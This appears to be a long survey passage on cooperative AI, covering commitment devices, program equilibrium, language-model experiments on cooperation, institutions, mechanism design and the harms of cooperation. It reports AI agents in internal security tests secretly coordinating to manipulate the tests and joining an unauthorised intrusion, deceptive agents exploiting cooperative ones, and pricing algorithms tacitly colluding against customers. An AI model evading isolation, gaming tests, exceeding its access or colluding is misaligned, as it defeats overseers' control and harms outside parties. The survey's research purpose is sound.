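The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, each driver chooses at random and goes straight half the time, so they crash one time in four. Swerving is then worth 0.75 on average (half of 1 plus half of 0.5). Going straight is also worth 0.75 (half of 1.5), so neither driver can gain by changing.

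Row can prevent the crash by visibly locking its steering wheel. Column then gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so it swerves. The drivers' combined payoff rises from 1.5 to 2, but Row gets 1.5 of that, so Column would have preferred to lock its own wheel first. Column's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so the commitment is not a Pareto improvement on random play.

If both lock their wheels, they are certain to crash. Suppose each driver must decide whether to lock without seeing the other's choice, and that if neither locks, they choose at random as before. This larger game has an equilibrium in which each driver locks 60% of the time. Both lock in 36% of cases. Neither locks in 16%, and a quarter of those also end in a crash, so the drivers now crash 40% of the time. Their average payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.6, so in this equilibrium, giving both drivers a commitment device makes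 both worse off. Researchers on conflict between AI systems call this danger a commitment race. A binding contract for both drivers to swerve would be safer and would give each a payoff of 1.

### Types and devices

Dafoe and colleagues sort commitments in two ways. A commitment is unilateral if one party can make it alone, and multilateral if it takes effect only when several parties consent. It is unconditional if it fixes an action in advance, and conditional if the action depends on what others do or on some event.

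Unilateral unconditional commitments are probably the easiest to make, because they require only a step that is hard to undo, such as a big shop signing the first lease in a new development or a large firm adopting a technical standard. Conditional commitments are harder, because a party has to bind itself to a pattern of behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that most conditional commitments in use are multilateral, like legal contracts.

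Unilateral, conditional commitments can also have the same combined effect as a joint, unconditional one. For example, under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, participating US states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same.

The agenda states that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the Prisoner's Dilemma and an unconditional one is not. That is true of a single promise, but Conitzer describes how a series of unconditional promises can also work. One player, Red, commits to cooperating with 40% probability, and the other, Blue, does the same. Red then promises to cooperate in 40% of the remaining cases, which raises its total to 64%, and they continue taking turns. If either refuses, the other stops too. With the agenda's payoffs, Blue would get 0.6 by refusing at its first turn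 (1.5 × 0.4) and 0.76 by refusing at its second (1.5 × 0.64 − 0.5 × 0.4). Both are less than the 1 it approaches by continuing. The method needs devices that randomise exactly as promised, which is easier to arrange for a program than for a person.

A commitment device can remove options, as the locked wheel does, or change what they are worth. Besides simple steps of this kind, Dafoe and colleagues list four classes of device:

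- **Reputation** serves as collateral, because a party that breaks its word damages its good name.
- **Delegation** hands the decision to a trusted third party.
- **Contracts** attach penalties to a breach, usually with courts behind them.
- **Hardware and cryptography** can enforce an agreement without a central authority, for instance through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out the terms automatically. Tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors could also show who was at fault in an accident.

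A small change in incentives can be enough. Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 0.6. Defecting still saves 0.5 but now costs 0.6, so both cooperate and neither has to pay. A mediator can get the same result without payments. It announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate their moves to it, but defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than playing for oneself, and it is better whenever the other player delegates.

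### The next round as a guarantee

Players who expect to meet again may not need a commitment device, since each can punish a broken promise later. The agenda's example is tit-for-tat, which, with the payoffs above, is subgame perfect only when the discount factor δ is exactly one third. A move against tit-for-tat affects only the opponent's next move, so cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 now and raises it by 1.5 in the next round, which is worth 1.5δ today. The loss and the discounted gain are equal only when δ is one third.

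Permanent punishment after one defection, as in the example of the two farmers, works over a wider range of δ. Conitzer and other game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. A defector gains 0.5 once and loses 1 in every later round. Those losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ is one third or more. The threat is credible because once both players are defecting, neither can gain by cooperating alone. But a single mistake or misunderstanding ends cooperation permanently.

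The threshold also assumes that players notice a defection at once. If the news takes k rounds to arrive, a defector collects 1.5 in each of those rounds before the punishment starts. Cooperation then holds only if δᵏ is at least one third. For a delay of two rounds, δ must be at least 0.58, and for five rounds it must be at least 0.80. Conitzer and Catherine Moon studied such delays in networks where news spreads from neighbour to neighbour. In their experiments on random networks, the outcome switched sharply between everybody cooperating and everybody defecting.

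### A promise that takes nearly everything

A player who can make conditional promises can also use them to take most of the gains from cooperation. Suppose Row commits to defect if Column defects, and to cooperate with a probability of 34% if Column cooperates. By cooperating, Column loses 0.5 and gains 0.51 on average (1.5 × 0.34), for a payoff of 0.01, compared with 0 if it defects. Column therefore cooperates if it cares only about its own payoff. Row gains 1.5 from Column's cooperation and loses 0.17 on average through its own, for a payoff of 1.33. As the promised probability falls towards one third, Row's payoff approaches 4/3 and Column's approaches 0.

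Under these terms, the players get about 1.34 between them instead of the 2 they would get from full cooperation. But neither does worse than under mutual defection, so the outcome passes the Pareto test. Any probability above one third, including 100%, would secure Column's cooperation, and Row picks the one that suits it best.

Column can resist if it can also commit. It might commit in advance to defecting unless Row promises to cooperate at least 90% of the time, and Row would then do best to agree. If both commit to incompatible demands at the same time, they both get nothing.

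Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that commitment makes threats as well as promises credible. They ask whether multilateral devices, such as legal contracts, might favour cooperation over coercion. Requiring consent would help Column in Chicken, where Row's locked wheel leaves Column with less than it could otherwise expect. It would help much less here, because Column would still prefer 0.01 to 0 if the same terms came as a take-it-or-leave-it contract. Consent prevents a party from ending up worse off than with no deal, but a fair division also depends on who writes the terms and whether the other side can make a counter-offer.

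### Programs that read each other's code

Programs can make a kind of commitment that people can't, because others can read the code that decides a program's actions. Dafoe and colleagues mention this idea in their discussion of understanding, calling it "program equilibrium", the name the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave it in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code and then chooses a move. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

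The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described it in the 1980s, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. Two copies cooperate and get 1 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, two copies will defect if somebody adds a comment to one of them, even though comments don't affect what a program does.

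Barasz and colleagues therefore studied FairBot, a program that responds to what its opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If its rules of proof never prove anything false, FairBot cannot cooperate with a program that defects against it.

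Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of P exists, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This reasoning follows from the programs' code, so ordinary arithmetic can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, whenever arithmetic can prove a statement of this form, it can also prove P itself. A proof of P therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate. The argument doesn't work for mutual defection, because FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate.

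FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 1 when it could have gotten 1.5 by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. Whether this is an improvement depends on whose welfare counts, since the exploited player loses three times as much as PrudentBot gains.

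A real program cannot search through proofs forever. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) explains that two FairBots that search only for proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough, and he credits this result to Andrew Critch. How high the limit must be is an open problem. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since used Lean to check the theory of such limited programs, though some of their results depend on unanswered questions about how long proofs must be.

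Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids proofs. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it runs the opponent's code to see what the opponent would do against it, and copies that move. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulation cooperates outright, which takes 20 steps on average. Each program back up the chain then copies that move, so both cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets only 0.075 on average (1.5 × 0.05), so it would do better to cooperate.

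Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this program does not generally work with three or more players. They designed others that do, if all the programs can draw on the same source of random numbers. They also proved that simulation without such a source cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's approach can.

All these results assume that the code shown is the code that will run, which trusted hardware could help ensure. They also assume that the code reveals something useful, but today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, and Levine observes that even their designers often cannot follow how they work inside. Partial information may still help. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only a probabilistic belief about which program they face. In their experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, more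 transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could support and the amount that survived when programs with higher payoffs spread through a population.

### Giving language models ways to commit

Reading an arbitrary program is difficult in practice. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the top three entrants in a 2013 tournament, in which programs received each other's code, ignored that code and played at random. Language models may be better at reading code, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them instead of formal proof, as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program.

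In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string. The test is easier than FairBot's task, because FairBot has to predict how a program will treat FairBot itself rather than a partner that always cooperates.

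The same researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for ten successive matches. Each agent could read its opponent's last program before writing its next one. Some agents had instructions to avoid deception, some to deceive when it was advantageous, and some to maximise their score. The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs soon stopped analysing each other's code and used simple strategies like tit-for-tat. Each match lasted ten rounds, so the agents could reward and punish each other without reading any code, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether readable code works as a commitment. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population that shifted towards the more successful types, and found that populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were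 both stable.

Glass wrote nine strategies in plain English instead of code. In each round, one player could split a sum equally or keep it all, and Claude Opus 4.6 made the choice by reading the other player's strategy and then applying that player's own. Always keeping the money scored lowest, and always sharing scored second lowest. The top-scoring strategy shared with anyone who would share with it. When two copies of this strategy meet, its text is equally consistent with sharing and keeping, and FairBot seems at first to have the same ambiguity. The model chose to share, but no theorem guarantees that another reader would.

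Two of the conditional strategies in that tournament refused to share with each other, because one punished unconditional sharers for subsidising selfish players, as PrudentBot would, and the other punished anyone who took from unconditional sharers. The game also favoured cooperators, since a share was worth about five times as much to the receiver as to the giver, compared with three times in the agenda's Prisoner's Dilemma.

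Models sometimes cooperate based on much less information. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. They mostly reasoned that a similar player would probably make the same choice. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. A dishonest opponent could fake a high score to get a model to cooperate and still defect, since similarity doesn't bind it to cooperate.

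Contracts and mediators are binding, whereas the models in Shi and colleagues' study could break their announcements with no penalty beyond the effect on later play. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models several ways to make defection less rewarding. They tested six models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and measured the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the players achieved. For contracts and mediators, each player proposed a design, the players voted, and they then played under the winning design if they accepted it.

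| Arrangement | Share of the cooperative gain achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, including the records of a partner's earlier partners | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract with payments | 80% |

In theory, every arrangement can support full cooperation in equilibrium. That equilibrium is subgame-perfect for all of them except the simpler form of reputation, for which it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under each arrangement, so none guarantees cooperation. Reputation did badly partly because the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which defeats the purpose of reputation. Mediators did less well than contracts mainly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often declined to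 delegate to them. Repetition, mediators and contracts each achieved at least 99% of the gain when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that shifted towards the models that earned more.

The experiment's software enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's plan, so the experiment tested whether models can design and use commitment devices, not whether they would hold in a real market. The gains also differed between models. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 14% more, on this scale, than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 44% less. Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude was sometimes too generous with players who defected.

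## Institutions: norms, voting and mechanism design

The contracts in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment held because the software enforced them. Elsewhere, institutions do this. They are the last of the agenda's four capabilities, and Dafoe and colleagues sort them into conventions, norms and formal rules.

A convention sustains itself. If everyone else in a country drives on the left, a driver who wants to avoid a crash will drive on the left too. Norms add social rewards and punishments, which are needed when people's interests partly conflict. For example, pushing into a queue saves time but draws angry looks. Formal rules, such as those in a constitution, go further by assigning roles, powers and penalties.

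An institution is centralised if some authority can make and enforce decisions for the group, and decentralised if none can. Formal institutions are usually centralised, but not always. For example, users of a file-sharing network might at first refuse to send files to people who share nothing. The network's software can later apply the same rule automatically by slowing those people's downloads, with nobody in charge.

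Decentralised institutions can arise without a designer. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal security tests found a way to message each other, although they were supposed to work in isolation. They divided up tasks, developed shared conventions and organised efforts to manipulate the tests. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into another company's systems.

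Laboratory evidence is harder to interpret. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Ashery's group in which language models settled on shared names for things without central coordination. But *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that the experiment used a classic game, so the models may have been repeating what they learned about it in training.

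### Changing the game

Most of the skills in the agenda help an agent play a given game well. An institution can also change the game, for instance by attaching a fine to defection or by linking one negotiation to others, as the World Trade Organization does. In *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*, a talk at the agenda's workshop, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished playing a game from designing one. He thought it fairly clear how AI could help with playing but less clear how it could help with design, and asked whether there could be "an AI of constitutional design". Dafoe and colleagues also credit him with the conjecture that changing the game is the harder and more important problem.

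There is a good case for this conjecture. One skilled player can do little in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, but a suitable fine makes cooperation the best choice for everyone. However, a designer has to foresee how people will respond to a rule and needs the power to enforce it. The people affected will also disagree about which rule to adopt, so choosing one is itself a cooperation problem. This blurs the distinction between playing a game well and choosing its rules, since choosing the rules is then another game to play well. The agenda also treats tit-for-tat both as a strategy within a repeated game and as a norm. The conjecture is therefore more useful as advice about where to direct research than as a testable claim.

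### How sanctions hold a norm in place

Suppose seven people each have 20 tokens and can contribute any number to a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. Each token a person contributes returns only about 0.23 tokens to them, so anyone who contributes nothing ends up about 15.4 tokens better off than if they had contributed all 20. Now suppose each person can spend one token to take three from someone else. If the other six all do this to a free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, which is more than they gained by not contributing.

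But punishing someone costs a token, so each member would rather leave it to the others. One remedy is to punish members who fail to punish. A member who keeps their token then loses three if even one other member punishes them. Hadfield (2025) argues in *Alignment is social* that anyone who wants to understand a group's norms should therefore watch what its members punish, as well as what they do. People also need a shared source, such as a council of elders or a court, to predict what others will punish. In her work, even "silly rules", which have no direct effect on welfare, help sustain this system.

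Another remedy is to put one member in charge of fines. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) models a leader who observes contributions and receives a punishment budget every round. Ordinary members no longer have to pay for enforcement, but in the model nobody can fine the leader.

Sanctions work less reliably on language models than on people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by roughly 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of simulated players. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had models play the seven-player game described above and choose in each round whether to join a group that allowed punishments and rewards. Llama 3.3 nearly always joined and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini joined 28% of the time and contributed 5.4, though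 both models are now old. People in a similar experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but the most cooperative models hardly ever punished anyone, so something other than the threat of punishment seems to have kept those models contributing.

High contributions alone don't show that a group has a norm, because its members may just be copying each other. A norm also involves expectations about what others do and what one ought to do. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tried to measure these expectations. Twelve agents, in groups of four, played a game of contributing to a shared pool for 20 rounds with 10 tokens each. After every round, each agent privately reported what contribution it thought was typical and what it thought was acceptable. In some runs, the agents could talk before contributing. In others, they rated one another, and agents with poor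 ratings had more trouble getting into good groups.

Asking the questions raised contributions in all four of the small models tested, by between 0.6 and 1.4 tokens. Each agent saw its earlier answers when making later choices, so the measurement was also an intervention. Over time, the agents came to agree on what was typical and, less closely, on what was acceptable. In three of the four models, agents that had contributed less than they called acceptable tended to contribute more in the next round. Partner choice mainly sorted the agents in this experiment, since poor ratings reduced low contributors' future opportunities but barely changed how much they contributed. Discussion led to a much larger correction.

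### Reputation systems

Traders who rarely meet twice cannot punish each other directly. Reputation systems, such as the ratings on eBay, let later partners do it.

Suppose traders play the agenda's Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner in every round. Each partner has a probability q of knowing that a trader has cheated before, and defects against known cheats. An honest trader gets 1 in every round. A cheat gets 1.5 in the first round and an average of 1.5(1 − q) afterwards. Honesty is at least as good as cheating if δq is at least one third, where δ is the discount factor. With δ at 0.9, the news must reach at least about 37% of later partners.

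News of defections can travel as gossip. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites experiments in which people acted on third-party reports even when the reports were unreliable, and *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies public gossip among self-interested language models. But a bare list of defections can mislead, because it doesn't distinguish cheating from a justified refusal to cooperate with a known cheat, which should not harm a trader's reputation. In theory, records of a partner's earlier partners help to tell the two apart, though they did not help the models in Tewolde and colleagues' tests. *The Reciprocity Gradient* also cites a 2018 analysis in which well-known rules for judging others could become unstable once observers had different information.

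Törnberg emphasises a further problem, that the owner of an AI agent can escape a bad record by copying the agent, replacing it or running it under a new name. He therefore wants an identifiable person or organisation to be accountable for each agent. For scientific publishing by AI agents, he also suggests that operators earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit their own. A new identity would presumably start with no credits, so an operator would gain nothing by discarding an old one. Törnberg warns that such a scheme could encourage superficial reviews or collusion.

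### What a voting rule cannot do

A group that wants to choose its own rules needs a way to combine its members' preferences. Suppose a voting rule takes each voter's ranking of three or more options and produces a ranking for the group. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with two or more voters, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
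- The group's ranking is complete and consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always follows.

Majority voting on each pair fails the second condition. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

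A rule that gives points for each place fails the fourth condition. Suppose a first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. Three voters rank the options ABC, and two rank them BAC. A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the two voters move A to last place, A falls to 6 points and B wins, although all five still rank A and B against each other as before. The two voters prefer B, so they have a reason to lie by ranking C above A. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that some voter will sometimes gain by lying under any rule that can elect any of three or more options, leaves nothing to chance and has no dictator.

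Dafoe and colleagues point out that voting rules can encourage honesty when preferences have a helpful structure. For example, three flatmates want the heating at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each prefers temperatures closer to their own favourite. If they set it to the middle request, the flatmate who wants 23 gains nothing by asking for 30, because the middle request is still 20.

### A mechanism that rewards honesty

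Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good result, ideally by giving them a reason to tell the truth. One family of such rules, the Groves mechanisms, applies when people can put a monetary value on outcomes and can make payments.

Suppose Ines, Jon and Kim must choose between plan A and plan B. Each reports what each plan is worth to them, and the plan with the higher total wins. Each person then pays the loss their presence imposes on the other two.

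| | Value of A | Value of B | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Jon | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Kim | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Plan A wins 8 to 6. Without Ines, B would have won 6 to 3, and Jon and Kim would have received 6 between them instead of 3, so Ines pays 3. Without Jon, B would have won 6 to 5, so Jon pays 1. Kim doesn't change the outcome and pays nothing. After paying, Ines and Jon each gain 2.

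No one can do better by lying on their own. If Ines reports any value above 3 for A, A wins and she pays 3. If she reports less than 3, B wins and she gets nothing. Jon is in the same position, with a threshold of 1. Kim could make B win by reporting more than 8, but would then have to pay 8 for a plan worth 6. A person's report affects their payment only by changing which plan wins, and they pay what that change costs the others.

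Two people lying together can defeat the mechanism. If Ines and Jon both report 10 for A, A would still win without either one's report, so neither pays. Here the lie only saves them a payment of 4, but it would also work if A were worth just 2 to Ines and 1 to Jon, and the group would then get the worse plan. Software agents make this easier. Kim could take part under two names, report 9 for B under each, and get plan B without paying.

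The payments also have to go somewhere, and sharing them equally among the three would give Kim a reason to misreport. With a report of 6, Kim would receive a third of 4, or about 1.3. By reporting 7.9 instead, Kim would raise the others' payments to 7.8 in total without changing the winner, and would receive 2.6. Designers have found subtler ways to return part of the money. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), a program that used a language model to propose and improve such rules rediscovered one of the researchers' published designs on its 65th attempt.

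### Leaving the design to a machine

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people could decide what an institution should achieve and AI could work out how to achieve it. Their example is the AI Economist, a project that simulated taxation. In *The AI Economist* (2021), simulated workers learn by trial and error how to earn a living under the current taxes, while a simulated government learns which taxes bring the results its designers want, and each keeps adapting to the other. In a later simulation, *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), the planner also has to infer the workers' hidden traits from their behaviour.

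Such a planner learns from simulated people, so its rules may fail with real ones. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tested a machine-designed rule on human players in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Groups of four paid coins into a fund that grew by 60%, and a referee then divided it. One player received 10 coins in every round, and the other three each received between 2 and 10. The team trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained the referee to win the imitators' votes. New groups of people then played under the machine's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which to use again.

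The machine's rule won 66% of the votes against equal shares and 61% against shares in proportion to contributions. It won 54.5% against a rule that rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they gave, though it had no clear advantage where starting wealth was most unequal. The machine had learned a harsher version of that rule, which paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of their coins. Its rule also won 63% of the votes against trained human referees, whom the team paid according to the votes they won.

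Koster and colleagues also tested an approach closer to the AI Economist's, training another referee on simulated players that learned to maximise their own returns. When starting wealth was unequal, this referee paid out mainly to the three poorer players. With real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Overall, 57% of people preferred the referee trained on imitations of human play. The two referees did about equally well when everybody started with the same amount.

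Recent work applies the idea to societies of language-model agents, with rules in plain English. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar and Saito (2026) used a program to repeatedly rewrite a set of rules and keep the versions that worked best. The resulting society scored 0.556 on a measure of stability, compared with 0.249 under rules that only required agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 0.332 under rules written by Claude Opus 4.5. Less than 1% of its agents' actions were talking or similar social behaviour.

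Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared rules from this kind of search with rules that the agents proposed and voted on themselves. In one of their games, six agents could pay into a pool and punish each other. The search found its rules using a pool that multiplied contributions by 1.5, and the team then lowered the multiplier without changing those rules.

| Pool multiplier | No rules | Rules from voting | Rules from search |
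|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The rules from the search required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to punish anyone who did not. These rules worked best at first, but they still required contributions when the multiplier was 0.75 and every contribution destroyed value. The voting agents could see the multiplier and adapted their rules to it. Niranjani and colleagues stress that these agents never proposed paying to punish each other. The agents sometimes adopted a 5% penalty for low contributions, but their rules relied on voluntary compliance. The team suggests starting with rules from a search and letting the agents amend them. In a separate trading game, neither kind of rule made a significant difference.

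### Would people accept the result?

Dafoe and colleagues worry that machine learning may produce institutions that work much better but are harder to understand and prove things about. They ask how much of people's attachment to democratic voting comes from its results and how much from its simplicity and transparency. They take growing mistrust of elections in several countries as a sign that simplicity and transparency matter a good deal.

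An experiment on sharing a common pool supports them. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) had a manager give out units from a pool of up to 200 to four players. Whatever the players returned grew by 40%, and they kept the rest. When the manager gave everyone equal amounts, people returned too little, and only 5% of games ended with all four players still active. When it gave in proportion to earlier returns, no game ended that way, because anyone who once returned nothing never received anything again. A manager trained by trial and error learned to cut off such players for a few rounds and then tempt them back with a generous offer. About 36% of its games ended with all four still active, and the players' total earnings were far higher.

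The learned policy was difficult to explain, so the team wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule gives everyone equal amounts when the pool is full and rewards earlier returns more heavily as the pool shrinks. At 190 units, about a third of the allocation is still equal, and at 150 almost none is. The rule matched the first learned manager's total earnings and produced less inequality. A retrained manager later earned players somewhat more, but players preferred the simple rule, which they called fairer and easier to understand. They may have preferred it partly for its more equal results, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of being able to understand a rule.

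The agenda's trade-off may therefore be fairly mild where people can turn what a machine has learned into a short rule. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) takes the same approach for players who share resources across a network. Nobody has yet shown that this approach would work for something as complicated as a tax code. The Niranjani experiment also suggests that a rule anyone can read may still fail when conditions change.

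Acceptance also depends on who decides. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a German experiment in which people considered AI decisions in public administration more legitimate when the AI supported human officials than when it replaced them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people may reject systems that work if they cannot see who wrote the rules or obtain a credible review. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) showed 181 people policy decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who could explore other people's experiences of the issue, collected by an AI interviewer, judged the decisions more legitimate. In the Democratic AI study, players could vote against the machine's rule. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and leave the adoption of any such policy to elected representatives.

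## Harms that better cooperation could cause

Dafoe and colleagues treat harm to people outside an agreement as one of three dangers in making people and machines better at cooperating. Many agreements affect people who have no say in them, unlike the players in the Democratic AI study, who could vote against a rule they disliked.

Cooperation within a group can harm people outside it. Criminals on hidden websites, for example, use cryptocurrencies and reputation systems to trade with strangers, much as honest sellers do on eBay. Interest groups work together to transfer wealth from the rest of society to themselves, and a country that becomes more united may threaten its rivals. Cooperation can also replace competition that was benefiting everyone else, as when firms collude to keep their prices high. Societies forbid such collusion, along with other harmful kinds of cooperation, such as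 students sharing answers in an exam.

Another danger is coercion, which means getting something from others through threats or force. All four capabilities can help an agent coerce others. Understanding people includes knowing their weak points, and an agent that can make honest messages believable can also make lies believable. Commitment devices can make threats credible as well as promises, and someone who knows how to design institutions can design them to secure obedience.

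The remaining danger is that developers may be unable to teach cooperation without also teaching coercion and rivalry. Contracts involve coercion, since they work because each side accepts a punishment for breaking them. Dafoe and colleagues do not think coercion is always bad, and give the example of parents who stop a child from running into the road. Competition between groups has been one of the greatest drivers of cooperative skill, and it suits learning agents because their opponents improve along with them. But an agent that learns teamwork this way also learns to beat other teams.

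### The case for optimism

Despite these dangers, Dafoe and colleagues propose that "large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence" tend to make people better off overall. They offer this as a baseline hypothesis and give three reasons for it:

- Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, and harm to outsiders is only a second-order effect.
- Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides make them, as when two chess players both take lessons. Gains in cooperative skill add up.
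- Historically, large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic or quarrelling ones.

The first reason is true but incomplete, because a "second-order" harm can still exceed the direct gains. Suppose two firms fix prices, each gains 2, and their customers lose 5. Both firms are better off, but the overall result is a loss of 1. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on the circumstances, and claim only that the direct gains will often outweigh the harm.

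One possible reply is that broadly distributed cooperative competence would help the customers too. They could offer the firms 4.5 to go back to competing, which is more than the 4 the firms gain from fixing prices and less than the 5 the customers lose. But the customers would still be 4.5 worse off than if the firms had never learned to collude. There may also be thousands of customers, each with a reason to let the others pay.

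### Pricing programs that learned to punish

Dafoe and colleagues mention a risk that pricing software might collude without communicating. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed in simulated markets that it could. In the main experiment, two sellers of similar products each chose one of 15 prices in every period. Each seller used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. Each program remembered only the last pair of prices, so its table covered 15 × 15 = 225 situations and had 3,375 entries.

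An entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging price a in situation s. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α was 0.15, and the discount factor δ was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually did so less often. Nobody told them to collude, and they could not exchange messages.

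Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and measured profits on a scale where 0% is the profit in the Nash equilibrium of a single round and 100% is what a monopolist owning all the firms would earn. Profits averaged 85% with two programs, 64% with three, and 56% with four.

High prices do not prove collusion, since a badly trained program might miss a chance to undercut its rival. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival then cut its own price, in one example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the total profit of the program that made it. Programs that had no memory, or were set to maximize only current profit, made little extra profit.

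From the sellers' point of view, this is a good example of cooperation. Like the adjusted version of tit-for-tat, it punishes a defection and then forgives it. But when prices in this market move from competitive to monopoly levels, the two sellers together gain about 23 for every 100 potential customers, while those customers lose about 39 in consumer surplus.

The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach stable behavior, which is far too slow for a real firm to train them this way in a live market.

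### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market. In each period, each copy saw prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program.

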